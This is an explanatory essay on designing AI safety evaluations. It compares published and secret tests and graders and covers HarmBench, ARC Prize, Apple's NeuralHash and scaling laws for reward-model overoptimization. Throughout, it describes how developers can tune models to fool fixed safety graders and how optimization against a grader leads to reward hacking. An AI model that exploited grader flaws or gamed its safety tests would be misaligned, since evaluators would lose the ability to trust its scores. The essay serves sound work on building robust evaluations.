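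The employer can instead announce two formulas, each favouring a different task, and say that a coin toss will decide between them after the work is done. In the simplest version, only one task gets paid. If the worker does some of both, the difference in effort between the cheap task and the expensive one is

$$\bar e - \underline e = \frac{\ln \lambda}{r\beta},$$

where $\lambda$ is how many times more the expensive task costs per unit of effort, $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk and $\beta$ is the rate of pay. A more cautious worker, or one with more money at stake, splits its effort more evenly.

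Returns to effort are linear here, yet a cautious worker still spreads effort across the tasks, because they would rather have 5 for certain than a coin toss between 10 and 0. A worker who is indifferent to risk does only the easier task. Getting balanced effort costs the employer more, since a cautious worker wants extra pay to accept an uncertain wage.

Ederer and colleagues prove that the coin toss loses to a published formula unless three conditions all hold:

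- The worker knows which task it finds cheaper and the employer doesn't.
- The worker is cautious enough to put some effort into both tasks.
- The employer's need for balance outweighs the worker's preference for one task.

Even then, the coin toss isn't always the best choice. It works best when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when the worker is very cautious and performance is easy to measure accurately.

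Developers of AI models probably know better than an evaluator which parts of a test they will find easy. Balance matters in safety as well, since protecting privacy perfectly doesn't make up for a chatbot helping people build weapons. It is less clear whether developers are cautious in the right way, especially in a pass/fail test like the invented licensing test. The developer in the earlier example has 10 units of effort to divide between two tasks, with linear returns. If the pass mark is 4, a 5/5 split always passes. If it is 6, a 5/5 split always fails, while putting everything into one task passes half the time. A developer that only cares about getting its licence will then gamble, however cautious it is. A random test with too high a pass mark can therefore encourage the narrow effort it was meant to prevent.

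### Secret tasks in AI testing

*Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for NeurIPS 2026 by Truong, Wang and colleagues, turns the argument into theorems about AI tests. It starts from the set of all tasks that matter, $\mathcal F$, and gives each task $f$ a relevance $\mu(f)$, such as how often people need it. A model's value to society is its average performance over these tasks, weighted by relevance. The evaluator knows about only some of the tasks, and the developer may know about others, perhaps from its internal tests.

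Their first theorem is that a fixed, published set of tasks that leaves out some relevant ones cannot guarantee that the developer will build the model that is best for society. To prove it, they take any model that doesn't get the top score and invent an omitted task on which that model is so good that it would be the best choice overall. The developer still builds the model with the top score, because doing well on the omitted task earns the developer nothing.

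This worst case doesn't mean that every published test leads to a bad model. The same construction would defeat a random test if neither the developer nor the evaluator had thought of the missing task.

In the random version, the evaluator draws a single task from those it knows and publishes the model's score on it. The developer doesn't know which tasks the evaluator has, so it prepares for the ones it thinks might come up. If $\tilde\pi$ is the developer's belief about how likely each task is, society's loss compared with the best possible model is at most

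$$4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi).$$

$B$ is the largest difference between any two models' scores on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 equally relevant tasks and the developer thinks the test will draw evenly from only 900 of them. The distance is then 0.1 and the loss is at most $0.4B$. If the developer expects only 700 of them, the formula gives $1.2B$, which is no guarantee because the loss can never be more than $B$.

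This formula leaves out the evaluator's actual knowledge. An evaluator with 90 tasks could get a developer to work on all 1,000, as long as the developer believed that any of them might come up. The method relies on the developer overestimating what the evaluator knows, which becomes harder to sustain with each test.

A test on one task is also very noisy. Using $k$ tasks cuts the variance of the score to roughly $1/k$ of its former size, but it shows the developer more of what the evaluator tests. Truong and colleagues assume that the developer starts with a correct idea of what matters to society and then updates it towards what it sees in the tests. After $t$ rounds, they bound the loss by

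$$\Delta_t \le 4B\,\frac{kt}{kt + |\mathcal F|}.$$

With 1,000 tasks and 10 revealed per round, the developer has seen 100 tasks after 10 rounds, and the bound is $4B \times 100/1{,}100 \approx 0.36B$. From round 34 on, the bound exceeds $B$ and no longer guarantees anything.

These numbers are limits on the loss, not forecasts. A standard inequality would reduce the constant from 4 to 2, which would keep the bound below $B$ until round 100. On the other hand, the proof weights the developer's starting belief as heavily as 1,000 observed tasks. A developer that changed its mind more readily would learn the evaluator's habits much sooner.

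The paper's remedy is for the evaluator to keep correcting its choice of tasks, using reports of failures in real use and audits of what the test leaves out. If a tenth of the mix of tasks changes each round, old observations become outdated and the developer never has more than about 100 useful ones. By the same formula, the bound then stays at about $0.36B$. Drawing fresh questions from the same mix doesn't help, because the developer can still learn what the mix leaves out.

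Truong and colleagues also ran a simulation based on the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They extracted eight underlying skills from the answers and gave the evaluator tasks that used only four of them. The simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among the skills. When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer neglected the other four skills, however many tasks there were. With random tests, a developer that knew about all eight skills and practised on enough tasks came close to the best result for society, while a developer that knew about fewer skills did worse. The simulation assumed how the developer would respond, so it can't show that a real company would behave this way.

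### From secret tasks to secret graders

*Strategic Evaluation* is about hiding tasks, and the evaluator in the invented licensing test already hides its questions and writes new ones each time. Whether to hide the grader too is a separate question. In the paper's model, a developer can raise its score on a task only by getting better at it, and there are no grader mistakes to exploit.

The reasoning does carry over if the evaluator has several graders with different flaws and picks one at random. Suppose a unit of effort on a trick adds 3 points on the one grader with the matching flaw, while a unit on real safety adds 2 points on any grader. If the developer knows which grader it will face, the trick adds more points. With two equally likely graders, the trick adds only 1.5 points on average, so real safety adds more. Noise, the other worry Truong and colleagues raise, is also smaller here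 because the evaluator can still ask thousands of questions.

But if the same trick works on both graders, it still gains 3 points, and choosing between them at random doesn't help. This is a concern because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the public safety graders it compared tended to fail on the same answers.

A single secret grader is a weaker case, because the evaluator isn't choosing anything at random. It relies on the developer not knowing the grader, and the developer can learn about it. The developer might guess that the grader resembles a public one, such as Llama Guard, and practise on that. How well this would work depends on how often tricks that fool one grader also fool another.

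A grader is easier to keep secret than test questions are. When an evaluator tests a chatbot through a company's service, every question passes through the company's computers, and the company could record it. The grader runs on the evaluator's own machines, so the company sees only the scores. An evaluator that releases one overall grade per test therefore reveals its grader much more slowly than its questions.

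### How secrecy can backfire

Hiding a rule doesn't stop people from trying to learn it. When the German credit agency SCHUFA kept its scoring formula secret, campaigners asked the public to donate their data to help reconstruct it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when people respond to a rule they have only partly worked out. It defines the "price of opacity" as the error rate when people respond to their estimate of the rule, minus the error rate when they know the rule.

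A small mistake in estimating the pass mark can cause many wrong rejections. Suppose again that applicants' scores are spread evenly from 1 to 100, but that each extra point now costs a tenth of what acceptance is worth. Jury has to raise the pass mark to 59 to keep out everyone below 50. If the mark is public, all the qualified applicants reach it and every decision is correct. If the mark is secret and applicants believe it is 58, everyone from 50 to 57 moves up to 58, one point short. Jury rejects them and the applicant who was already at 58, a total of 9 of the 51 qualified applicants.

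Ghalme and colleagues prove that keeping a rule secret must reduce accuracy if the share of people whose outcome changes as a result is more than twice the published rule's error rate. They also tested the effect of secrecy on 20,222 loans from the lending site Prosper, using a classifier designed to withstand gaming and simulated applicants who learned the rule from examples. When the applicants had few examples, secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and roughly half of the creditworthy applicants missed out on an approval they would have received under the published rule. With 4,096 examples each, secrecy still lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

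The lender does damage by designing its rule for people who know it and then hiding it from them. If the lender could predict what applicants would believe, it could allow for that too. Secrecy can also make the lender's decisions more accurate, since mistaken beliefs sometimes lead unqualified people to give up or aim at the wrong target. So the study is an argument against raising the pass mark in expectation of gaming while also keeping the rule secret. An AI evaluator that did both could fail a safe chatbot because its developer had misjudged what the grader would accept. Small developers would probably suffer most because they can afford fewer practice runs, much as loan applicants with fewer contacts had less to learn from.

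Secrecy can also do harm if the secret version of a test rewards slightly different things from the public one. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI companies, their customers and 13 benchmarks. In some runs, language models played the companies, investors and regulator, and in others these actors followed fixed rules. The paper compared each benchmark's published score with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark best matched. Satisfaction was calculated from what the products could really do.

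In the runs with language models, making all 13 benchmarks private narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on 10 of them and widened it on the three that tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The researchers had assumed that a private benchmark would weight skills somewhat differently from its public version, as a stand-in for contamination and for training aimed at the public test.

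The clinical benchmark shows why the gap can widen. Its public version mostly rewarded knowledge, but the companies had become better at reasoning, because the 13 benchmarks as a group rewarded reasoning more. The private version moved some credit from knowledge to reasoning. A hypothetical model that scores 0.4 on knowledge and 0.6 on reasoning gets 0.47 if knowledge counts for 65% of the grade and reasoning for 35%, and 0.50 if each counts for half. The score rises, but a doctor using the model is no better off. On most of the other benchmarks, the change moved scores closer to satisfaction.

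This means that the 10 successes support secrecy less than they seem to. In the rule-based runs, the change in scoring accounted for 93% to 96% of the effect. On 11 of the 13 benchmarks in those runs, secrecy made the scores more accurate but didn't measurably change the products' real abilities. When Dave and colleagues kept the scoring the same and only made the benchmarks private, the consistent pattern disappeared, and each gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs.

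However, the simulation doesn't fairly test whether secrecy deters gaming. Even the "public" benchmarks hid the exact importance of each skill, so the companies always had to estimate it. The researchers also didn't instruct the companies to target the private tests, and a developer that sets out to beat a particular grader might behave differently.

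## The case for publishing the design and holding back the grader

An evaluator can publish what its test measures, the rubric, and the studies comparing its grader with human raters, and keep secret only what it can easily replace. When a model does the grading, the obvious parts to hide are the questions and the official grader's weights, at least while that grader is in use. This lets outsiders judge whether the test is good without letting developers practice against the exact grader that will score their models.

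### Kerckhoffs's principle

The idea comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. One, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, was that it should do no harm if the enemy captured the whole system. Another was that users could change the key whenever they liked. Armies lose machines and manuals, and a single leak ruins a cipher whose design has to stay secret, whereas an army that keeps only the key secret just needs a new key.

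A grader is harder to replace than a cryptographic key. A computer can generate a new 128-bit key, as good as the old one, in a fraction of a second, but somebody has to build a new grader and check it against human judgement. For *HarmBench*, a test of harmful requests, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) selected 600 answers for people to label, tuned prompts for GPT-4 until its verdicts matched the labels well, and then trained a smaller model to imitate GPT-4. The training took 15 rounds, with 10,000 to 15,000 newly sampled answers in each.

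An old grader may also reveal a lot about its successor, whereas an old key reveals nothing about the new one. If the evaluator saves money by reusing its human labels, the two graders will probably share some mistakes. A developer can also make a decent guess at which model the evaluator turned into a grader, because there are only a modest number of strong candidates, compared with about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible 128-bit keys.

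Publishing ten graders and drawing one at random for each test would not give the evaluator the equivalent of a real key. A developer could filter its chatbot's answers with all ten, and an answer that passes them all will pass whichever one is drawn. The secret therefore has to be the grader itself, which is expensive to replace.

### Content and design

Truong and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI tests in their paper on private benchmarks. They recommend publishing a benchmark's design and keeping its content private. The design is what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that its scores measure it. The content is the questions, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an output is right, and the procedure for combining the results into one number.

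It isn't entirely clear whether Truong and colleagues would publish the scoring or hide it. Their definition makes the decision rule part of the content, and they criticise Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots, for turning votes into rankings with a fixed and public formula. But they also list scoring criteria and scoring methods among the things to publish. The most sensible reading is that an evaluator should publish the rubric, which sets the standard for a good answer, and keep secret the weights of the model that applies it. Truong and colleagues would hide the pass threshold too, but a licensing regulator could hardly do that, since companies need to know what the law requires of them.

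One of their examples is the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades for different demographic groups. Similarly, when NIST tests face recognition software, it keeps its test images secret, often even after the test ends, but publishes its protocols, each product's error rates and analyses of problems such as demographic bias.

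Both are easier cases than a chatbot test. NIST knows which photographs show the same person, and most SAT questions have one right answer, so there is little in the scoring to inspect. A chatbot test relies on a fallible model for scoring. Hiding that model also hides its mistakes, so outsiders depend much more on the accuracy figures the evaluator chooses to publish.

### One grader for practice and another for the final score

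In the simplest arrangement, developers practise on a public grader and the evaluator uses a second, private one for official scores. MLCommons already does roughly this, with open graders for practice and a secret ensemble for the official test.

HarmBench also has two graders. It tests methods of attacking chatbots as well as the chatbots themselves, so the person tempted to game the grader is often someone who has built an attack and wants its results to count as harmful. The official "test" grader is a fine-tuned version of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The "validation" grader is a fine-tuned version of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, trained on half of the same data. An attack may query the validation grader without limit while searching for prompts that work, but Mazeika and colleagues forbid optimizing against the test grader.

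Anyone can download both graders from *HarmBench Classifiers* (2024), a collection published by the Center for AI Safety, which helped build the test, so only the rule protects the test grader. That may be enough for researchers who want their results taken seriously, but it wouldn't be for a company that can't sell its product unless it passes.

The two graders also make many of the same mistakes. On the human-labelled answers, the validation grader made 51 errors and the test grader made 41, and 26 of these were on the same answers. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that the graders are different enough for the test scores to stay valid. The overlap looks too large for that to be reassuring. If the errors were unrelated, two graders would share only three or four of them on about 600 answers. Here, about half of the validation grader's mistakes were also mistakes by the test grader.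 (The published figures don't quite fit together, since the validation grader's stated accuracy of 88.6% would mean about 68 errors, but the overlap would still be far above chance.)

The two base models come from different companies but make some of the same mistakes, so choosing another model family doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Their shared training data may be the cause, or some answers may be hard for any grader.

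The Trojan Detection Challenge (2023), a contest with some of the same organisers, kept its graders from contestants. In one part, teams wrote programs that generated prompts to make a chatbot misbehave, and hidden classifiers determined which prompts had worked. Teams could make five submissions a day during a practice phase of about three months. For the five-day final, *TDC 2023 Update* (Mazeika, 2023) limited each team to five submissions in total and said that teams would receive only their scores.

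The organisers had people, rather than the hidden graders, decide the winners. They took 500 random test cases from each of the ten highest-scoring entries, had three people label each case, and ranked the entries by the majority verdicts. A team that had fooled the graders would still have had to fool the people. The labelling took up to 15,000 judgements, which is a lot of work for a contest but not much for a national regulator.

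### Several levels of secrecy

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that measure how well AI systems work out unfamiliar rules. It offers a well-developed system for deciding who sees which questions. Its earlier versions have no grader to hide, because a program can check whether an answer is right.

Under its current rules, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, publishes some tasks and keeps a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models. The semi-private tasks have to pass through the companies' computers, so ARC Prize makes the companies agree not to retain them, and admits that some may leak anyway. It decides its prize competition with a fully private set that only a few trusted parties can see.

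ARC Prize's main defences against leaks from the semi-private set are the agreement not to retain data and a new version of the test roughly every year. It also watches the gap between scores on the public and semi-private tasks. If people have tuned their systems to the public tasks, the public scores should be higher. If the gap later narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. When outside researchers submit a system for verification on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize accepts the score only if the system's public and semi-private scores are within 3 percentage points of each other.

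An evaluator with two graders could make the same kind of comparison. If a chatbot gets a perfect score from the practice grader and a noticeably lower one from the official grader on the same answers, its developer may have tuned it to the practice grader. The evaluator would first need to know how far apart the two graders' scores usually are. ARC Prize has set a different limit for each version of its test, from 3 points to 15, because the public and semi-private tasks aren't always equally difficult.

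### A grader as a service

A company can also let people use a grader without giving them a copy. OpenAI tried this with GDPval, a test built from real professional work such as legal briefs and nursing care plans. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, of which OpenAI released 220. Experts took over an hour on average to compare two pieces of work, so OpenAI trained a grader to predict their preferences and offered it to the public. According to the guide from Inspect Evals, an open collection of AI tests, people requested grading by uploading their model's work and filling in a form. This process is slow, so the grader would have been a poor tool for training a model.

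The grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. A coin toss would score 50% on the measure Patwardhan and colleagues used, which gives half credit when one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner. OpenAI built the grader on GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts when grading work from OpenAI's more capable models. In *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI called the grader an experimental service and said it wasn't yet reliable enough to replace experts.

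According to EvalScope's *GDPval*, the guide to another testing toolkit, OpenAI has since stopped accepting grading requests, so users have to arrange their own grading with the public rubrics and example answers, and the results aren't official. As with Perspective API, nobody else can keep the original grader running, but people can still build a substitute from the published rubrics.

### Sealed exams and rotation

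Secrecy can be temporary. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes a test modelled on the international olympiads for school students. The organisers first publish the rules, including time limits and how scoring works. They then collect tasks, encrypt them and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the encrypted file, so that anyone can later check that nobody changed it. Developers hand over their models, or commit to a particular version, before they see any tasks. The organisers run every model under the same conditions, announce the scores, and release the tasks and the scoring code.

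Once a developer has committed to a model by handing it over, it can't use anything it learns about the test to change that model. So the organisers only have to keep the grader secret until the models are handed over, or until scoring ends if a model is still running on its developer's computers. To keep a grader secret permanently, they would have to protect it through years of submissions and staff turnover.

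Nobody has run the full LLM Olympiad, and Cruz and Aji acknowledge that it would need organisers whom people trust. They also prefer tasks that a program can check, and don't think an LLM judge should have the final word. But smaller contests have done parts of what they propose. For a preview of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize let entrants practise on three public games and planned to rank the finalists on three private ones, which it would release after submissions closed. The Trojan Detection Challenge held back graders as well as questions, and about seven weeks after it ended, Mazeika announced the release of the held-out data and models. Anyone can now follow its *Starter Kit for TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) to score a new method with the contest's graders and compare it with the official results.

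A regulator can't hold one exam a year if companies release new chatbots every month. It could instead use each grader for a fixed term, then replace it and publish its weights. Outsiders could eventually check every score, and no developer would have the weights of the grader in use.

The drawback is that a change of grader can look like a change in the chatbot. Suppose 0.5% of a chatbot's answers violate the rubric, and both the old and the new grader catch 95% of violations. The old one wrongly flags 0.1% of safe answers and the new one wrongly flags 0.3%. The reported violation rate rises from 0.57% to 0.77%, so the chatbot seems to violate the rubric about a third more often, even though it hasn't changed. To avoid this confusion, the evaluator would have to score the same answers with both graders and publish both results.

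Making the new grader different enough is harder. If the evaluator retrains the same base model on mostly the same labels, publishing the old grader gives developers an excellent practice copy of the new one. Unlike Kerckhoffs's army, the evaluator faces a trade-off, because a different base model and fresh labels would help but would also make each replacement more expensive, which tempts the evaluator to keep each grader for longer.

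### Apple's second check

Apple once planned a system that combined an exposed model with a hidden one. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. A neural network called NeuralHash would reduce each photo to a short code, and the phone would compare the code with an encrypted list. The network had to run on customers' phones, so Apple couldn't expect to keep its weights secret. On August 18 a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar said he had extracted a version of it from an earlier release of the iPhone's software. Other people soon produced pairs of different images with the same code. Apple replied that the extracted version wasn't the final one.

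Apple had already planned for such false matches. According to its *Security Threat Model Review*, published on August 13, nothing would happen until an account had about 30 matching photos. Apple's servers would then check small copies of those photos with a second, independent hash, chosen to reject images altered to fool NeuralHash. Apple didn't release that second hash. Human reviewers would look at the photos before Apple reported anyone.

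Apple postponed the system in September 2021 after strong objections from privacy campaigners and abandoned it in December 2022, so nobody found out how well the hidden check would have worked. The case still shows that an evaluator can plan from the start for one of its models to leak.

The hidden check would have run only on photos that NeuralHash had already matched. It could protect innocent people from false accusations, but it couldn't catch somebody who altered an illegal photo so that NeuralHash missed it. The main worry in a safety test is that harmful answers will pass, so the secret grader has to check the answers that the public grader passes.

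### The licensing test with two graders

The regulator in the invented licensing test could combine several of these arrangements. It would publish the rubric, the grader prompt, the pass mark and the weights of an 8-billion-parameter practice grader. It would build the official grader from another company's base model and newly collected labels, and publish its error rates but not its weights. Every year it would replace the official grader and publish the retired one.

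In the earlier example, the developer filtered its chatbot's answers, leaving violations in 0.5% of them. If the filter is now the practice grader, that grader misses all of the remaining violations. If the official grader misses half of them too, which is roughly the overlap between HarmBench's graders, the measured violation rate is 0.25%, ignoring false alarms. The chatbot then rightly fails if the regulator allows 0.1%, instead of getting a perfect score, but it wrongly passes if the regulator allows 0.3%.

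The true overlap could be higher or lower than half. HarmBench's figure comes from a general sample of answers, and a developer that searches hard for answers that fool one grader may find ones that fool the other more or less often. The regulator would need people to check some of the answers that both graders had passed. If 0.25% of the answers are violations that both graders miss, people would have to read about 1,200 answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

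If the regulator withheld the practice grader too, it wouldn't slow developers down much, because they can already download public graders such as Qwen3Guard or Llama Guard. Releasing it also helps honest developers understand the rubric, which reduces the risk that a safe chatbot fails because its developer misjudged the test. And the filter in the example did make the chatbot much safer.

The stronger objection from people who want full publication is that everyone still has to trust the regulator about the grader, the part that matters most. An outside panel could help. Three academics review ARC Prize's methods and security, though not each result. A company that fails could also ask for people to regrade its flagged answers against the public rubric, without needing to see the official grader.

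A pass that should have been a fail is harder to correct. The company has no reason to appeal, and nobody else can rerun the official grader until the regulator retires it. By then the chatbot may have been on sale for a year. If a retired grader turns out to have been wrong, a research leaderboard has to do little more than correct a table, but a regulator would need the power to withdraw the licence and would have to be willing to publish the evidence of its own mistake.

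## What happens to quality when a model is optimized against a fixed grader

Optimizing a model against a fixed grader could make it better, make it worse, or improve it for a while and then make it worse. The last is the best-known result. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers at OpenAI optimized several models against the same reward model to different degrees and asked people to compare their summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

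How much this matters for a public grader depends on how far a developer can optimize against it before quality peaks, and how fast quality falls afterwards. Measuring that would take an enormous number of human judgements, so researchers usually use a larger model's judgements instead.

### Measuring the peak

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI introduced this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They used its choices between 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved. The small reward model represents the published grader.

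They used two of the methods described earlier: best-of-$n$ selection, where the grader picks one of $n$ answers, and reinforcement learning. To measure how far either method had moved the model, they used $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. For best-of-$n$ there is a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Picking the best of 16 answers therefore costs $\ln 16 - 15/16 \approx 1.84$ nats, which gives $d \approx 1.35$.

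The average gain in true quality, $R$, fitted a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{selection}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{training}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ mostly determines how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly further optimization undoes the gain. Both depend on the grader and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the selection formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it held when they then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. The training formula can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

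The table shows the two curves with illustrative coefficients that don't come from any real grader. Both curves use $\alpha = 1$, with $\beta = 0.2$ for selection and $\beta = 0.4$ for training.

| Optimization | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| Best of 1,400 (peak) | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Best of 60,000 | 10 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| Best of 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |
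| Training, at the peak | 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| Training, twice as far | 80 | 8.96 | 1.10 |
| Training, 2.7 times as far | 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

With these numbers, selection is hard to overdo because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Best of 16 already gets 79% of the largest possible gain, and a developer would have to sample about 200 billion answers to each question before the gain fell back to zero.

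Training is easier to overdo, since each step builds on the one before. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If quality peaks after 1,000 steps, the illustrative curve has it back where it started by about step 2,700. (The KL figures for selection and training aren't comparable, because training uses up far more KL to get the same improvement.)

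Larger graders and graders trained on more data stayed reliable under more optimization. Graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than guessing. True quality didn't peak any earlier when the optimized model was larger, although the experiment covered only two sizes. A penalty on KL divergence, which developers often add to keep a model close to its starting point, had much the same effect on true quality as stopping the run early.

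One question from the experiment shows what a bad grader can reward. The model was asked, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the grader scored a sponge highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the grader's top answer was a tornado, which got 0.90 from the grader and −0.34 from the gold model. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which got 0.95 from the grader and 0.55 from the gold model, higher than the gold model's score for the sponge.

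That last score points to a weakness in the whole method, because a gold model is only another grader. The gold model and the small ones came from the GPT-3 family, so they probably shared some mistakes, and the experiment counts a shared mistake as good quality. The models used were also far less capable than current ones. Gao and colleagues say their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

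### Graders without a peak, and graders with an early one

A grader's scores can be wrong without doing any damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a grader that adds the same amount to every score. It still ranks answers perfectly, so picking the answer it scores highest never lowers quality.

The effect of optimization depends on whether the answers with the very highest scores are actually good. Suppose quality rises steadily with the grader's score, from 0 to nearly 1, except that the top-scoring 1% of answers are worthless tricks. A random answer has an average quality of 0.49. The highest-scoring of 10 answers averages 0.81, but the highest-scoring of 100 averages only 0.36, because 63% of the time at least one of the 100 is a trick, and the grader picks it. So optimizing against a grader that is right about 99% of answers can make a model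 worse at a KL divergence of only 3.6 nats from the original model.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare optimizing against a fixed grader to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. They argue that quality changes direction at most once as optimization increases, so it can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. That is true if answers get better and then worse as the grader's score goes up, but a grader with several separate flaws could produce more turns. A developer that sees quality dip therefore can't be certain that it has passed the highest point.

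Quality can also rise and then fall when there is no separate reward model. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and a developer could use a public grader to label the pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three of these methods on summaries, using existing preference data and GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Quality peaked and then fell with all three methods, and the training curve from the OpenAI experiment fitted the results well. Models that were free to move far from the original often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. But the fall isn't inevitable, since the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, showed little or no decline under one method.

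Accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't reliably predict which graders will stay accurate when models are trained against them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work in which graders that reason in writing before giving a score did better on validation tests than graders that score immediately. That advantage shrank, and often reversed, once developers trained models against the graders.

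### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more training data helped, but they didn't find a simple formula for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one.

They treated the scores of a reward model with 70 billion parameters as true quality and used it to compare 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 questions. They then trained graders with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each grader, they tried best-of-$N$ selection on 128 new questions, with $N$ up to 8,192, and recorded the largest gain in true quality at any $N$.

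This largest gain grew in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, plus a constant, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest grader, this fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.571 for a straight line in $M$. A plain $\ln M$ fit almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact form is uncertain for that grader, but either way extra data brings sharply diminishing returns. The pattern held when the researchers added enough random noise to change a third of the labels.

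Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain, $\Delta$, in a simplified model where the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the question.

The formula combines two limits:

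- A model that starts by choosing without any knowledge of quality, and then moves at most $K$ nats, can raise average quality by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.
- $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others. So the most anyone can do with the data is pick the best relevant answer among those $2M$, and the best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean.

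With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, the formula for the second limit allows at most $\ln(600{,}001) \approx 13.3$ nats of useful optimization, for a gain of at most $5.2\sigma$. Doubling the data adds 0.7 nats and raises the maximum gain to $5.3\sigma$. Supporting 20 nats would take about 243 million comparisons, roughly 800 times as many. The assumption that $p = 1$ is generous, and if only one answer in a thousand is relevant to a given question, the same 300,000 comparisons support 6.4 nats.

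The formula gives 13.3 nats as the point beyond which more optimization can't help, but quality could start falling well before then, so it isn't a safety limit. A real grader might also support more than 13.3 nats. The model behind the formula assumes that a grader has no information about answers missing from its training data, whereas real graders start as language models already trained on a great deal of text, and an LLM judge can give useful grades without any comparison data. The experiment doesn't settle this, since the best of 8,192 reaches only 8 nats. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and real training runs to future work.

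### A grader that can't be retrained

Developers who train against their own reward model have a standard remedy for over-optimization. They stop, collect fresh human judgements on the model's new answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimate what this is worth. If a training run covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage, the gain becomes

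$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k).$$

With the illustrative coefficients, a single grader produces no gain at $d = 12.2$, but four graders used in turn produce a gain of 6.8. The 6.8 is surely optimistic, since the formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, each round of retraining brings less improvement than the last.

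A published grader that an official test depends on stays at $k = 1$. The evaluator can't improve the copies developers already have, so the amount of useful optimization those copies support stays fixed while developers' computing power grows. By the formula from Aouad and colleagues, replacing the grader with one trained on twice as many comparisons would add only 0.7 nats of useful optimization. A replacement would probably help more if it had different flaws, or was trained on the answers that fooled the old grader, than if it just had more data of the same kind.

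A developer with the weights can retrain its own copy of the grader on fresh human judgements and optimize against that, which should produce a better model. But the official score still comes from the original grader. If the original still rewards a trick that the retrained copy doesn't, the developer has to choose between a better model and a better score.

### Gains that people confirm

Search engines provide the best evidence that optimizing against a judge can really improve a system. In 2024, teams submitted search systems to TREC, an annual evaluation run by NIST. Each system returned a ranked list of 100 passages per query. The organisers had the passages graded by people and by Umbrela, an open-source tool that prompts a language model to rate relevance. The two methods ranked the systems similarly, and the organisers concluded that Umbrela could replace human graders.

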